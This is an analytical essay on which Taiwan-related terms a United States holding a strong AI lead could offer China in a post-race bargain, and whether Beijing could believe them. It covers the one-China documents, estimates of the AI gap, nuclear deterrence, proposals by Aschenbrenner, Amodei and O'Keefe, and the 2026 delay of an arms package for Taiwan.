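# What Terms on Taiwan a Dominant United States Could Offer Beijing, and Whether Beijing Could Believe Them

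## What is in dispute over Taiwan, and what would American dominance mean?

Taiwan is an island of about 23.5 million people, some 160 kilometres off southeastern China. It has its own elected government, army and currency. The People's Republic of China (PRC) has never governed it but claims it as a province. The split dates from 1949, when the Communist Party won the Chinese civil war and the defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to the island. "Republic of China" is still the formal name of the state there. The United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan, but it sells the island weapons and might fight for it, so many analysts consider the Taiwan Strait the most likely place for a war between the United States and China to begin.

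Artificial intelligence has added a new reason to think about how the dispute might end. Some American writers and officials (called race advocates here) hold that the United States should reach the most powerful AI first and settle terms with China afterwards. They think that once Beijing sees it has lost, Washington can offer it security and a share of the benefits. Such a bargain would have to include terms on Taiwan, and Beijing would have to believe them. This assumes a dominant United States, meaning one whose AI lead has given it a large military and economic advantage over China. That has not happened and may never happen.

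### Who claims what

Under its one-China principle, Beijing maintains that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the PRC government is its sole legal government. Its standing offer to the island is "one country, two systems", under which Taiwan would accept Chinese sovereignty and keep some of its own institutions. Chinese leaders say they would rather unify peacefully, but they refuse to rule out force. *The role of diplomacy in US management of cross-Strait relations* (2026), Bonnie Glaser's policy brief for the Brookings Institution, describes the offer as overwhelmingly unpopular on the island and reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, insists the issue cannot wait for future generations.

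Taiwan's parties disagree about its status. President Lai Ching-te, of the Democratic Progressive Party, holds that neither the Republic of China nor the PRC is subordinate to the other, that Taiwan is already sovereign and so does not need to declare independence, and that its people should decide its future. The Kuomintang, the main opposition party, accepts the "1992 Consensus", a formula on which both sides agree that there is one China. In the Kuomintang's reading, each side keeps its own view of what that means. Beijing will not hold talks unless Taipei accepts the formula, which Lai rejects. The two governments have had no official dialogue since 2016.

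Washington recognises the PRC as the sole legal government of China but has never endorsed Beijing's claim to Taiwan. It takes no position on Taiwan's final status, provided the two sides settle the matter peacefully and in a way that people on the island accept. Glaser notes that American officials rarely say outright that they consider the island's status unresolved, because Beijing would probably react strongly.

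Each government accuses others of upsetting "the status quo", but each means something different by it. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, gave Beijing's version in 2005, when he said the status quo was that the two sides had not yet reunified but had always belonged to one China. On this view, Taiwan is already changing the status quo if it behaves like a separate country, and so is any foreign power that helps it. For Lai's government, the status quo is that Taiwan is already a separate country, a working democracy that Beijing does not rule. The American version is looser, roughly that neither side should change the situation by force or on its own. James Kelly, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, told Congress in 2004 that the United States did not support unilateral moves to change the status quo "as we define it", but he left the definition open.

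One obvious term for a deal is a status-quo guarantee, in which the United States promises not to support a change in Taiwan's status and China promises in return not to use force. Suppose an American cabinet secretary then flies to Taipei to sign a trade agreement. Washington would call the visit unofficial and permitted by American law. Beijing already calls such visits official and a breach of what the two countries have signed. Without an agreed list of what counts as a change, each government could sincerely accuse the other of cheating within a year.

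### The documents

Washington's one-China policy differs in substance from Beijing's one-China principle. The American policy is a set of documents and stock phrases that have built up since the 1970s, and much of it is deliberately ambiguous.

The three communiqués are joint statements by the American and Chinese governments, and the US Senate ratified none of them. In the first, from 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait regard Taiwan as part of one China, and did not challenge that view. American officials insist that acknowledging the view does not mean sharing it. The second established diplomatic relations in 1979. In the third, from August 1982, Washington agreed to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, though the sales have since grown.

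Under the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979, the United States maintains unofficial relations with Taiwan, helps it keep a sufficient self-defence capability, and preserves its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The Act does not commit the United States to using that capacity, and successive presidents have mostly declined to say whether, or in what circumstances, they would fight. Defenders of this policy, known as strategic ambiguity, hope that doubt will deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence.

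The Six Assurances are promises that Ronald Reagan's administration made to Taipei in 1982. Washington would not set a date for ending arms sales, consult Beijing about them in advance, mediate between Taipei and Beijing, revise the Taiwan Relations Act, alter its position on sovereignty over Taiwan, or press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing. A president who offered Beijing limits on arms sales or a new formula for Taiwan's status would probably break more than one of these promises.

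China's main legal text on Taiwan, the Anti-Secession Law of 2005, provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major event occurs that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification run out. The last condition is the troubling one for Taipei, because Beijing alone would judge when it had been met, and Taiwan could not rule it out by showing restraint.

Official American language on Taiwan is less settled than it was. In February 2025 the State Department deleted the sentence "we do not support Taiwan independence" from its fact sheet on Taiwan. Some months later it took down the whole fact sheet, and it had not restored it by March 2026, when Glaser published. The 2025 National Security Strategy does not mention the one-China policy.

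### How big is the AI lead?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the term for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, which is close to common usage. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. A decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in 2014, is enough power to get one's way against any rival and to keep that position. Dominance is weaker, since a dominant United States could outproduce and outfight China in most places and still be unable to dictate to it.

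Today's lead is much smaller than either. On an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests of model capability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind.

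Other measures give very different results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. The gap depends heavily on the task. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers then had the same model attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The cyber test seems more relevant to military power.

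The newest figures show the gap widening. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a December article on a Chinese business-news site, reports that no Chinese model remains in the top ten ranked by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scores 47, which is 18 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was 4 points. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complex tasks, where Chinese models do worse. But even on the new version, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month.

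However, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded in a joint November report that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as a model that Americans had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

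Washington partly controls how wide the gap between American and Chinese AI grows. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from America, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If the United States closed those channels, its lead could grow without a new American breakthrough.

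None of this amounts to dominance. An eight-month lead in models might become a large military advantage if AI sped up its own development so sharply that a few months brought years of ordinary progress. The lead might also matter little if advantage depends on how widely a country uses AI. Kyle Chan told the House select committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. They want AI working in factories, hospitals and laboratories, and a ranking of the best models would leave out much of that.

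Taiwan's chip plants also make it part of the AI race. Companies train and run advanced AI on advanced chips, and Glaser puts the island's share of the world's most advanced chips at more than 90 percent. A war that stopped the plants would deprive American AI developers of hardware, and control of the plants would be valuable in itself.

### Could an AI lead beat nuclear weapons?

China has nuclear weapons that can reach American cities, so what American dominance would mean depends largely on whether AI could take that protection away. Experts disagree about whether it could. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or enable missile defences to stop every incoming warhead.

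James Fearon, a political scientist, argues the opposite in an essay collected in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He says nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape this threat, an attacker needs either a perfect first strike or a perfect defence. Nobody could rehearse the strike under real conditions, and an enormous number of things would have to go right in a single operation. The defender can meanwhile add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose its moves by something like a coin toss, which no intelligence can predict without information it lacks. A perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the other country along drug-trafficking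 routes. Fearon concludes that even a country with swarms of AI-directed drones could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

The argument is strong if AI is a better version of what exists today, but weaker if it is superintelligent. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash the people who run the arsenal, and he doubts that anyone can conclude much of use from a capability nobody can define. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Neither side has evidence that could settle this, because such systems do not exist.

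In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a government could attack because it fears losing its deterrent, even if the fear is mistaken.

Fearon's conclusion also leaves the case of Taiwan open, because it concerns taking territory from a nuclear power and Beijing does not hold Taiwan. To defend the island, the United States would have to stop an invasion fleet, which is far easier than disarming China. AI might therefore decide the military contest over the island while leaving China's deterrent intact. China could then survive as a state without an American promise, though Beijing might still want one about Taiwan. If the deterrent failed as well, Beijing would depend on American promises for nearly everything.

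### Threats and assurances

A landlord who tells a tenant to pay the overdue rent by Friday or face eviction is making a threat. The threat comes with an assurance, which may be unspoken, that the tenant can stay if they pay. An assurance is a promise not to harm the other side if it complies. A tenant who suspects that the landlord wants the building empty for a sale has little reason to pay, however real the threat, because the tenant expects to be evicted either way.

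Now suppose the landlord hires better lawyers and can evict anyone with almost no effort. The tenant will find the threat easier to believe but the assurance harder, because the same power would let the landlord take the money and start proceedings soon afterwards. A state that gains power over its rivals is in the same position. It can carry out its threats more easily, and its rivals have fewer ways to punish it for breaking its word. Its strength may reassure them in one respect, since a government with little to fear has less reason to attack, but they have to guess at its motives, which can change with an election.

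Glaser, quoting an article she wrote with Thomas Christensen and Jessica Chen Weiss, describes a credible assurance as a guarantee that a threat is "fully conditional on the behavior of its target". She wants American presidents to keep telling Beijing that they do not seek to use Taiwan to contain China, and that they would accept any outcome the two sides reach peacefully and with the consent of Taiwan's people. She also asks for assurances from Beijing, which could again keep its military exercises on its own side of the strait's centre line, which it tacitly observed from 1999 to 2019, or revise the Anti-Secession Law so that Taiwan is safe as long as it does not seek formal independence.

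Doubts about American dependability are already spreading in Taiwan, and Glaser warns that they could help Beijing persuade people there that unification on its terms is the only option left. An American promise firm enough to calm Beijing might sound to them like the start of abandonment.

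## What deal do advocates of winning the AI race have in mind?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the deal in three sentences of his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Once it is clear that the United States will decisively win the race to superintelligence, Washington would offer a deal to "China and other adversaries". It would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, they would accept common safety rules and nonproliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous AI from spreading. Aschenbrenner hopes that "a semblance of stability" would follow.

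He does not say there whether China could keep building its own advanced AI, who would check compliance, or how long the guarantee would last. Readers have to infer most of the deal from his reasons for proposing it.

### An offer from a two-year lead

Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years. With a lead of only two months, he argues, the Americans would be too afraid of China to slow down, even when they were unsure they could control their own systems. A two-year lead would let them use some of that time to work on safety. It would also give them overwhelming military power. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He expects that a comparable lead in superintelligence could even let the United States destroy a rival's nuclear weapons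 before the rival could use them. He is therefore assuming a decisive strategic advantage, which is more than dominance.

Aschenbrenner's first reason for expecting a deal is that China's leaders would know they could not win and would have no better option than to negotiate. Neither condition is certain. Beijing may find it hard to recognise that it has lost, since public measures of today's gap range from almost nothing to many months. Aschenbrenner's own advice would make this harder. In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of the same essay, he wants the core American researchers to move to a secure government site, under constant monitoring, so that China cannot steal their work. But a lead that Beijing cannot see will not persuade it to give up, so Washington would have to reveal some of what it had built. Beijing may also have an alternative to a deal. If Fearon is right that nuclear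 deterrence would survive even very capable AI, China could lose the race and still turn the offer down.

The second reason is that an offer might prevent a desperate attack. A government that expects to fall permanently behind may prefer to sabotage its rival's data centres while it still can. If it expects to be left alone and to share in the gains, it has something to lose by attacking. That seems sensible, but the offer may come too late. Aschenbrenner writes in a note that the temptation to strike would be greatest in a limited window, before the leader had turned its AI into a physical advantage such as missile defences or drone swarms. Yet Washington is supposed to make its offer only when victory is clear. The offer could still arrive in time if the outcome became obvious before the new weapons were ready, which is probably what he has in mind. Otherwise, the plan would rely on Beijing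 holding back because it expected good terms that nobody had yet offered.

His third reason is the nuclear precedent. The United States helped other countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and in exchange they joined a nonproliferation regime that American military power ultimately upheld. He calls this the only path "that's been shown to work", and he prefers it to an early treaty, which he thinks either side could break too easily.

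I don't think the precedent fits China very well. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, while five countries, including the Soviet Union and China, could keep theirs. Aschenbrenner's deal would put China in roughly the same position as Sweden or Japan under the treaty, and no nuclear-armed rival of the United States ever accepted that position.

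In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a critical review of the essay, Philipp Dubach (2026) adds that governments could control nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone who steals an AI model can copy it without limit.

### Coalitions that China might join

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described a more gradual route to a similar bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He calls it an "entente strategy", after the title of a paper then forthcoming from RAND, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its chip supply, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. The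 worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to take the same bargain as everyone else, giving up competition with the democracies in order to receive the benefits and avoid fighting "a superior foe".

Unlike Aschenbrenner, Amodei would make the benefits conditional on a country's support for the coalition's strategy "to promote democracy". He hopes democracies would then use AI to get uncensored information into autocracies through channels their governments could not block, helping people there push for reform. These terms are much worse for the Chinese Communist Party than Aschenbrenner's, because the party would be accepting help from a coalition that hoped to see it replaced. Max Tegmark, a physicist who considers the entente a danger to American security, reports that some people privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

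Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed something closer to a club. Its name comes from "Atoms for Peace", the speech in which President Eisenhower offered in 1953 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate the most advanced AI at home, so that it does not cause a catastrophe;
- to share the benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out;
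- to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, for example with export controls on chips and cloud computing.

A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips. O'Keefe would admit most states that accept the package, but leaves open whether members must be democracies. He sees a practical case for letting China in, because the club would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside.

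O'Keefe's proposal does not require the United States to win the AI race. He assumes only that it and its allies control most of the chip supply chain, as they did when he wrote. He promises China nothing about its security. Amodei implicitly promises that a country will not have to fight if it stops competing, but only Aschenbrenner offers an explicit security guarantee.

### What the authors have said since

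Amodei still wants democracies to get ahead first and bargain afterwards, but he has become harsher about autocracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he opposes selling China any chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He wants a dominant democratic coalition to contain autocracies and democratic intelligence services to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also sets out the stronger position that autocracy is unacceptable once AI is powerful enough.

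In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei about that last passage, which seemed to mean that the Chinese Communist Party could not continue to exist. Amodei replied that he had been exploring the view, not necessarily endorsing it. He said that if democracies committed to overthrowing every authoritarian government, those governments would act now, which could cause instability. He added that the interventionist view might still turn out to be right. He expects "some negotiation, implicit or explicit" over the world order after powerful AI arrives, and he wants liberal democracies to have the stronger hand in it. He does not think the leading country should simply take charge. He could imagine selling autocracies cures for diseases while still refusing them chips and data centres.

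His company, Anthropic, took a similar line in May in its policy paper *2028* (2026). The paper argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and it calls a lead a prerequisite for "favorable terms with authoritarian states". It expects a large lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but it does not spell out the terms. It also rejects the idea that the race has a finish line after which one side has won for good. If that is right, the moment when Aschenbrenner would make his offer may never arrive. The newsletter ChinAI disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, beginning with its two-year timetable for transformative AI.

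Aschenbrenner's and O'Keefe's proposals both date from the summer of 2024, and either man may have changed his mind since. American policy has not followed the path Aschenbrenner wanted. Dubach found that by May 2026 no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed to build AI, and that Washington had loosened its export controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell chips equivalent to its H200 to China, with a 25 percent levy on the revenue.

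### Where Taiwan comes in

Taiwan appears in these proposals mostly as a chip supplier or a place where war might start. Aschenbrenner points out that some forecasts for AGI and some for China's readiness to invade Taiwan fall around 2027. He compares the situation to one in which most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. The comparison is good, and it makes it more noticeable that he never says what would happen to the island under his deal.

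O'Keefe mentions Taiwan only as the home of the chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic names it once in its May paper, in a list of democracies whose companies developed the technology behind advanced chips. Amodei does not mention Taiwan when he describes the entente, but in January 2026 he treated it as a democracy to protect, especially against cyberattacks, and said he expected drones to be important to its defence.

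There may be an innocent explanation for this, since all three men were writing mainly to persuade Americans to take AI seriously, not to draft a treaty. They do want Taiwan on the democratic side, and O'Keefe's club depends on the island's chip plants. If Beijing gained Taiwan with the plants intact, the club would lose much of its power to cut China off. A dominant United States might have built enough plants elsewhere by then, but none of the three discusses that.

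In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025), Anders Corr strongly supports Amodei's proposed entente and writes that China would receive AI's benefits only if it stopped aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. Amodei set no such condition in the passage Corr quotes. Corr's guess is reasonable, since giving up competition with democracies could well include leaving Taiwan alone, but an official in Beijing could read the same passage and find no demand about Taiwan.

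### What would "noninterference" cover?

Aschenbrenner's promise of "noninterference in their affairs" is less clear for China than it would be for most countries, because Washington and Beijing disagree about whether Taiwan is China's internal affair. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 defines the Taiwan question as an internal affair in which no outside force may interfere. Washington made a similar promise in the communiqué of August 1982, declaring that it had no intention of interfering in China's internal affairs, but it never accepted that this ruled out arming Taiwan.

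Suppose the two countries sign Aschenbrenner's deal. A few years later, Chinese coast guard ships begin turning back freighters bound for Taiwan, and Beijing calls this customs enforcement. Can the US Navy escort the freighters?

Beijing counts Taiwan among China's internal affairs. On that reading, a US promise not to interfere in those affairs would bar the United States from breaking a blockade of Taiwan or selling it weapons to do so. Washington would have conceded the island, perhaps without the agreement mentioning Taiwan. Beijing would get what it most wants, but this is very unlikely to be what Aschenbrenner meant. He condemns the Chinese government for wanting to crush "a free neighboring nation", which can only be Taiwan, and he would hardly call a neighbouring nation one of China's own affairs.

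A narrower reading fits his essay better, in which the United States promises not to overthrow the Communist Party or meddle in how it governs the mainland. The navy could escort the freighters, and Washington could even recognise Taiwan as an independent state, without breaking that promise. A government whose nuclear weapons might no longer protect it would still have good reason to value a promise of survival. But the deal would give Beijing nothing on Taiwan, and could leave it with less than it has now if Washington treated the new agreement as a replacement for the communiqués. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the Party's survival is fully separate from Taiwan's status, because they have told their public for decades that Taiwan belongs to China, and losing it for good could endanger their hold on power.

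The negotiators could add a separate status-quo guarantee, which would have to specify whether turning back freighters counts as force. This might be the most practical version, but it goes beyond Aschenbrenner's three sentences. It would limit China's freedom to act in what it considers its own territory, so Beijing would regard it as a concession and might want something in return.

The two governments might instead leave the phrase deliberately vague, as they did with the wording on Taiwan in 1972. Vagueness has served both sides for decades, partly because neither could easily impose its own interpretation, but a dominant United States could. If the coast guard ships appeared, it could send the escorts and declare that it had kept its word. Beijing would expect this and so have a strong reason to ask for precise language.

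Even the narrow promise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the deal. To enforce nonproliferation, somebody would have to use inspectors, monitoring devices or spies to find out what Chinese data centres were doing, and perhaps shut some of them down. Beijing would ordinarily call all this interference, so the agreement would need a large exception for AI. Chinese officials can also read what American race advocates say elsewhere. Dubach quotes Aschenbrenner telling Patel in 2024 that one of the things at stake was "whether the CCP survives". Amodei, in his own interview with Patel, wondered whether everyone in an authoritarian country could have a personal AI model that protects them from state surveillance. Beijing would consider that interference, even though Amodei would presumably consider it a way of sharing the benefits of AI.

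## Which terms on Taiwan could Washington offer, and could it deliver them?

If race advocates ever made their offer, it would need terms on Taiwan, which Aschenbrenner left out. American and Chinese officials have argued for decades about what Washington might say, sell or promise. One possible term, a limit on arms sales, was at issue between Trump and Xi for most of 2026.

The terms in the table range from changing one word to ending American protection of Taiwan. Beijing has never published how much it values each term, so the last column is a rough judgement based on what Chinese officials ask for and how hard they press.

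| Term | What changes | What Beijing might give | How each side could check | How fast Washington could reverse it | Worth to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying the US "opposes" independence | Washington takes a side against one outcome | Fewer exercises, or trade concessions | Statements and exercises are public | In a sentence | Modest |
| Endorsing peaceful unification | Washington favours Beijing's preferred outcome but still rejects force | Talks with Taipei, no deadline | Words are public, patience is hard to measure | In a speech | Fairly high |
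| Status-quo guarantee | Washington promises not to support a change in Taiwan's status | A promise not to use force | Recognition is public, but a blockade can pass for customs work | In a day, and Beijing could not undo the damage | Low now, high if the US were dominant |
| Cap or freeze on new arms sales | Taiwan gets fewer new orders, old deliveries continue | Missiles and ships pulled back | Notices to Congress are public, satellites see most bases | In a day on paper, years in weapons | High |
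| End to all sales and deliveries | Taiwan must arm itself | Renouncing force | Large deliveries are hard to hide | Months or years | Very high |
| Limits on US forces and training | No trainers on the island, fewer warships nearby | Fewer patrols around Taiwan | Ships are visible, trainers are not | Days or weeks | Moderate |
| Ending the commitment | Washington announces that it will not fight for Taiwan | Settlement of sea disputes, acceptance of US forces in Asia | The statement is public, war plans are secret | In a speech, until Chinese troops land | Highest |

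### Changing the words

Washington usually says it "does not support" independence for Taiwan, and Beijing wants it to say it "opposes" independence. The current wording lets Washington stay out of the argument. If it said "opposes", it could expect Beijing to ask what it was doing to prevent independence, including whether it would punish Taipei for amending its constitution or redesigning its passport. The stronger word would also rule out an outcome that American policy leaves open in principle, in which the two sides peacefully agree to separate.

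Xi has tried to get Washington to say it "opposes" Taiwan independence by speaking as if that were already US policy. At the White House in September 2026, he urged Trump to "maintain the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", according to Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (German Marshall Fund). Trump did not repeat the phrase. After the two met again in November, the official Chinese account reported Trump saying only that the United States "does not support" independence (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump's State Department had removed that statement from its fact sheet 21 months earlier.

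A phrase that Washington can drop and pick up again so easily will not protect China. Beijing probably wants the stronger wording for its effect on people in Taiwan, who might take it as a sign that American support was weakening. The wording would also let Beijing claim that President Lai was already doing what Washington opposed, since he considers Taiwan sovereign already and has no declaration of independence to give up.

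Endorsing peaceful unification would go further. Washington would still insist on a peaceful process and the consent of Taiwan's people, but it would also say that it hoped for unification. Chinese officials asked Joe Biden for such a statement before he met Xi in November 2023, according to NBC News, and the White House refused. The danger for Taiwan is that Beijing could call unification peaceful even if Taipei had agreed to talks after Chinese ships cut off the island's gas imports without firing a shot. An American endorsement that left out the consent of Taiwan's people would come close to accepting such coercion in advance.

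### A promise to leave things as they are

Kenneth Lieberthal, who had worked on Asia in Bill Clinton's White House, proposed a status-quo guarantee in 2005. Beijing and Taipei would sign a framework under which, for 20 to 30 years, Taiwan would not declare independence and China would not attack. A deal between Washington and Beijing alone would be quicker to negotiate but would leave out Taiwan's government, whose behaviour it is meant to limit.

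Beijing would be very reluctant to rule out force. It regards the threat of force as the main deterrent to a Taiwanese declaration of independence, and promising a foreign government not to use it would suggest that Taiwan is an international matter rather than a domestic one. The closest thing to such a promise is one Trump claims Xi made, not to attack while Trump is president. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* lists this claim among Trump's more unsettling remarks about Taiwan. Even if Xi did make the promise, it expires when Trump's term ends in January 2029.

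The American half, a promise not to recognise Taiwan as an independent state, would be worth more to Beijing if the United States were dominant. Chinese leaders have little reason to fear recognition today, since they could respond with a war that would be ruinous for everyone. A dominant United States would have less to fear from such a war, so recognition would become a real possibility. The promise would then protect Beijing from the outcome it dreads most, and a term that is fairly mild for Washington could become one of the most valuable on the list.

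A promise not to recognise Taiwan would also be one of the hardest terms for Beijing to rely on. A president could recognise Taiwan in a single announcement, which a later president would find very difficult to take back, so the harm would be done before Beijing could respond. China could break its side of the deal gradually, with its ships inspecting a few freighters one month and more the next, and Washington would have to decide when the inspections amounted to a breach.

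### Arms sales

Beijing presses hardest on arms sales. When Washington announced more than $10 billion in sales to Taiwan in December 2025, China sanctioned 20 American defence companies, according to the Associated Press' *China sanctions 20 US defense companies over arms sales to Taiwan* (2025).

A freeze on new arms sales would take a long time to weaken Taiwan's defences much, because deliveries are so slow. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026) counts $30.16 billion in sales that have been notified to Congress but not fully delivered. The US notified Congress of a $2.37 billion sale of shore-based anti-ship missiles in October 2020, and Taiwan expected the first batch by the end of 2026. A rocket-launcher order from December 2025 should be complete in December 2032. If Washington stopped new sales tomorrow, Taiwan would still receive American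 weapons into the 2030s. If Washington resumed sales three years later, Taiwan's new orders would have to wait behind those other buyers had placed in the meantime.

Beijing seems to understand this. Shortly before the September meeting, Reuters reported that Xi would ask Trump to halt new sales and pause deliveries of weapons Taiwan had already bought. A pause in deliveries would affect Taiwan within months.

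Washington could offer to sell Taiwan fewer arms if China pulled back some of the forces facing the island. In October 2002 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, vaguely offered George W. Bush such a trade, involving the missiles China had deployed opposite Taiwan. Bush reportedly did not take it up. China could drive mobile launchers back to the coast in days, while Taiwan might need years to replace a cancelled order. A fair exchange would therefore require China to destroy weapons or close bases, and satellites could confirm some of that.

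Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher raise a more basic objection in *At Trump-Xi Summit, a Chance to Set the Terms on Taiwan* (May 2026) by asking how many weapons Beijing would accept Taiwan owning for its own defence. If the answer is effectively none, no cap will satisfy China for long.

A dominant United States could probably concede more on arms sales to Taiwan, because it could defend the island with its own forces and Taiwan's would matter less. But for the same reason, China would gain less from an end to the sales. It would win a symbolic victory but still face an American fleet it could not beat.

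### The $14 billion package

In January 2026 congressional leaders informally cleared a new arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion. It reportedly included Patriot interceptors, other air-defence missiles and anti-tank weapons. The administration did not take the next step, which was to notify Congress formally.

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xi's priority was to get him to scrap future arms sales to Taiwan and publicly oppose its independence, according to Kuo and colleagues. Xi got neither, at least in public. The two men also did not strike what commentators had called a grand bargain, which would have traded American commitments to Taiwan for Chinese concessions on trade. But Trump told Fox News that he was holding the arms package "in abeyance", that the decision depended on China, and that it was "a very good negotiating chip". He also said he had discussed the sales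 with Xi in great detail. When reporters raised the Six Assurances of 1982, under which Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales, he replied that 1982 was a long way back.

Other American officials described the sale differently. In June the State Department's top diplomat for East Asia said that it did not hinge on discussions with China (Martina and Brunnstrom, *Senior US diplomat says Taiwan arms sale does not hinge on China*, 2026). In August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican congressman, expected Trump to send the package to Congress soon (Focus Taiwan, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*, 2026). The administration's usual explanation was that it needed munitions for its own war in Iran. O'Connor and colleagues point to two notices it sent to Congress in October that are hard to reconcile with this explanation, one for 2,020 Javelin anti-tank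 missiles for Egypt and one for 500 Patriot interceptors for Ukraine.

Xi visited the White House on September 24. Twelve days earlier, the Japanese news agency Kyodo had reported that Beijing threatened to cancel the visit if Washington approved new arms sales to Taiwan. Neither government mentioned arms in its account of the meeting. The two leaders agreed to meet twice more before the end of the year, and each upcoming meeting gave Trump another reason to delay the package. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute said he could not imagine it moving before early 2027.

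In early October, officials in Taipei were discussing another possibility, that Washington might split the package into smaller batches to annoy Beijing less. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, told parliament he had not heard of such a plan, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it has not heard new US arms sales will be* (2026). Older orders kept arriving, and the first two of 66 F-16 fighters landed in Taiwan on October 2. O'Connor and colleagues attribute the jets' delays to weather and maintenance, not to the summit.

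The first of the two extra meetings took place in Shenzhen on November 19, at a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump that the United States must keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan, and the White House was still holding the package that day, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they may extend a trade truce that expires on January 10.

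AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) suggests that Trump has little to show for the delay. China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for the year, but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Shipments of rare earths, minerals that American industry needs, were still far below their level before the trade war worsened in 2025. Two Americans whom Washington considers wrongfully detained were still in custody. Beijing had not received everything it wanted either, since a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

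### Was the delay good bargaining?

A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, defends using arms sales this way. It argues that Washington has always armed Taiwan partly to influence Beijing, and that an unsent package gives a president something to offer. Its best evidence is a memorandum Ronald Reagan wrote on August 17, 1982, the day of the third communiqué, which made any reduction in sales "conditioned absolutely upon the continued commitment of China" to a peaceful solution. The commentary also distinguishes bargaining from consultation. Washington gives Beijing a veto if it asks permission, but keeps control of the decision if it sells more when China threatens Taiwan and less when China holds back.

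This would be a sensible policy, but it does not describe 2026 very well. Reagan tied arms sales to how China behaved toward Taiwan, whereas the 2026 hold seems to have been tied mainly to trade and to keeping the summits pleasant. China kept sending aircraft and ships around the island, and nobody has shown that Trump asked it to stop in return for the delay. It is also hard to tell bargaining from consultation when a president says he has gone over the arms package in detail with Xi.

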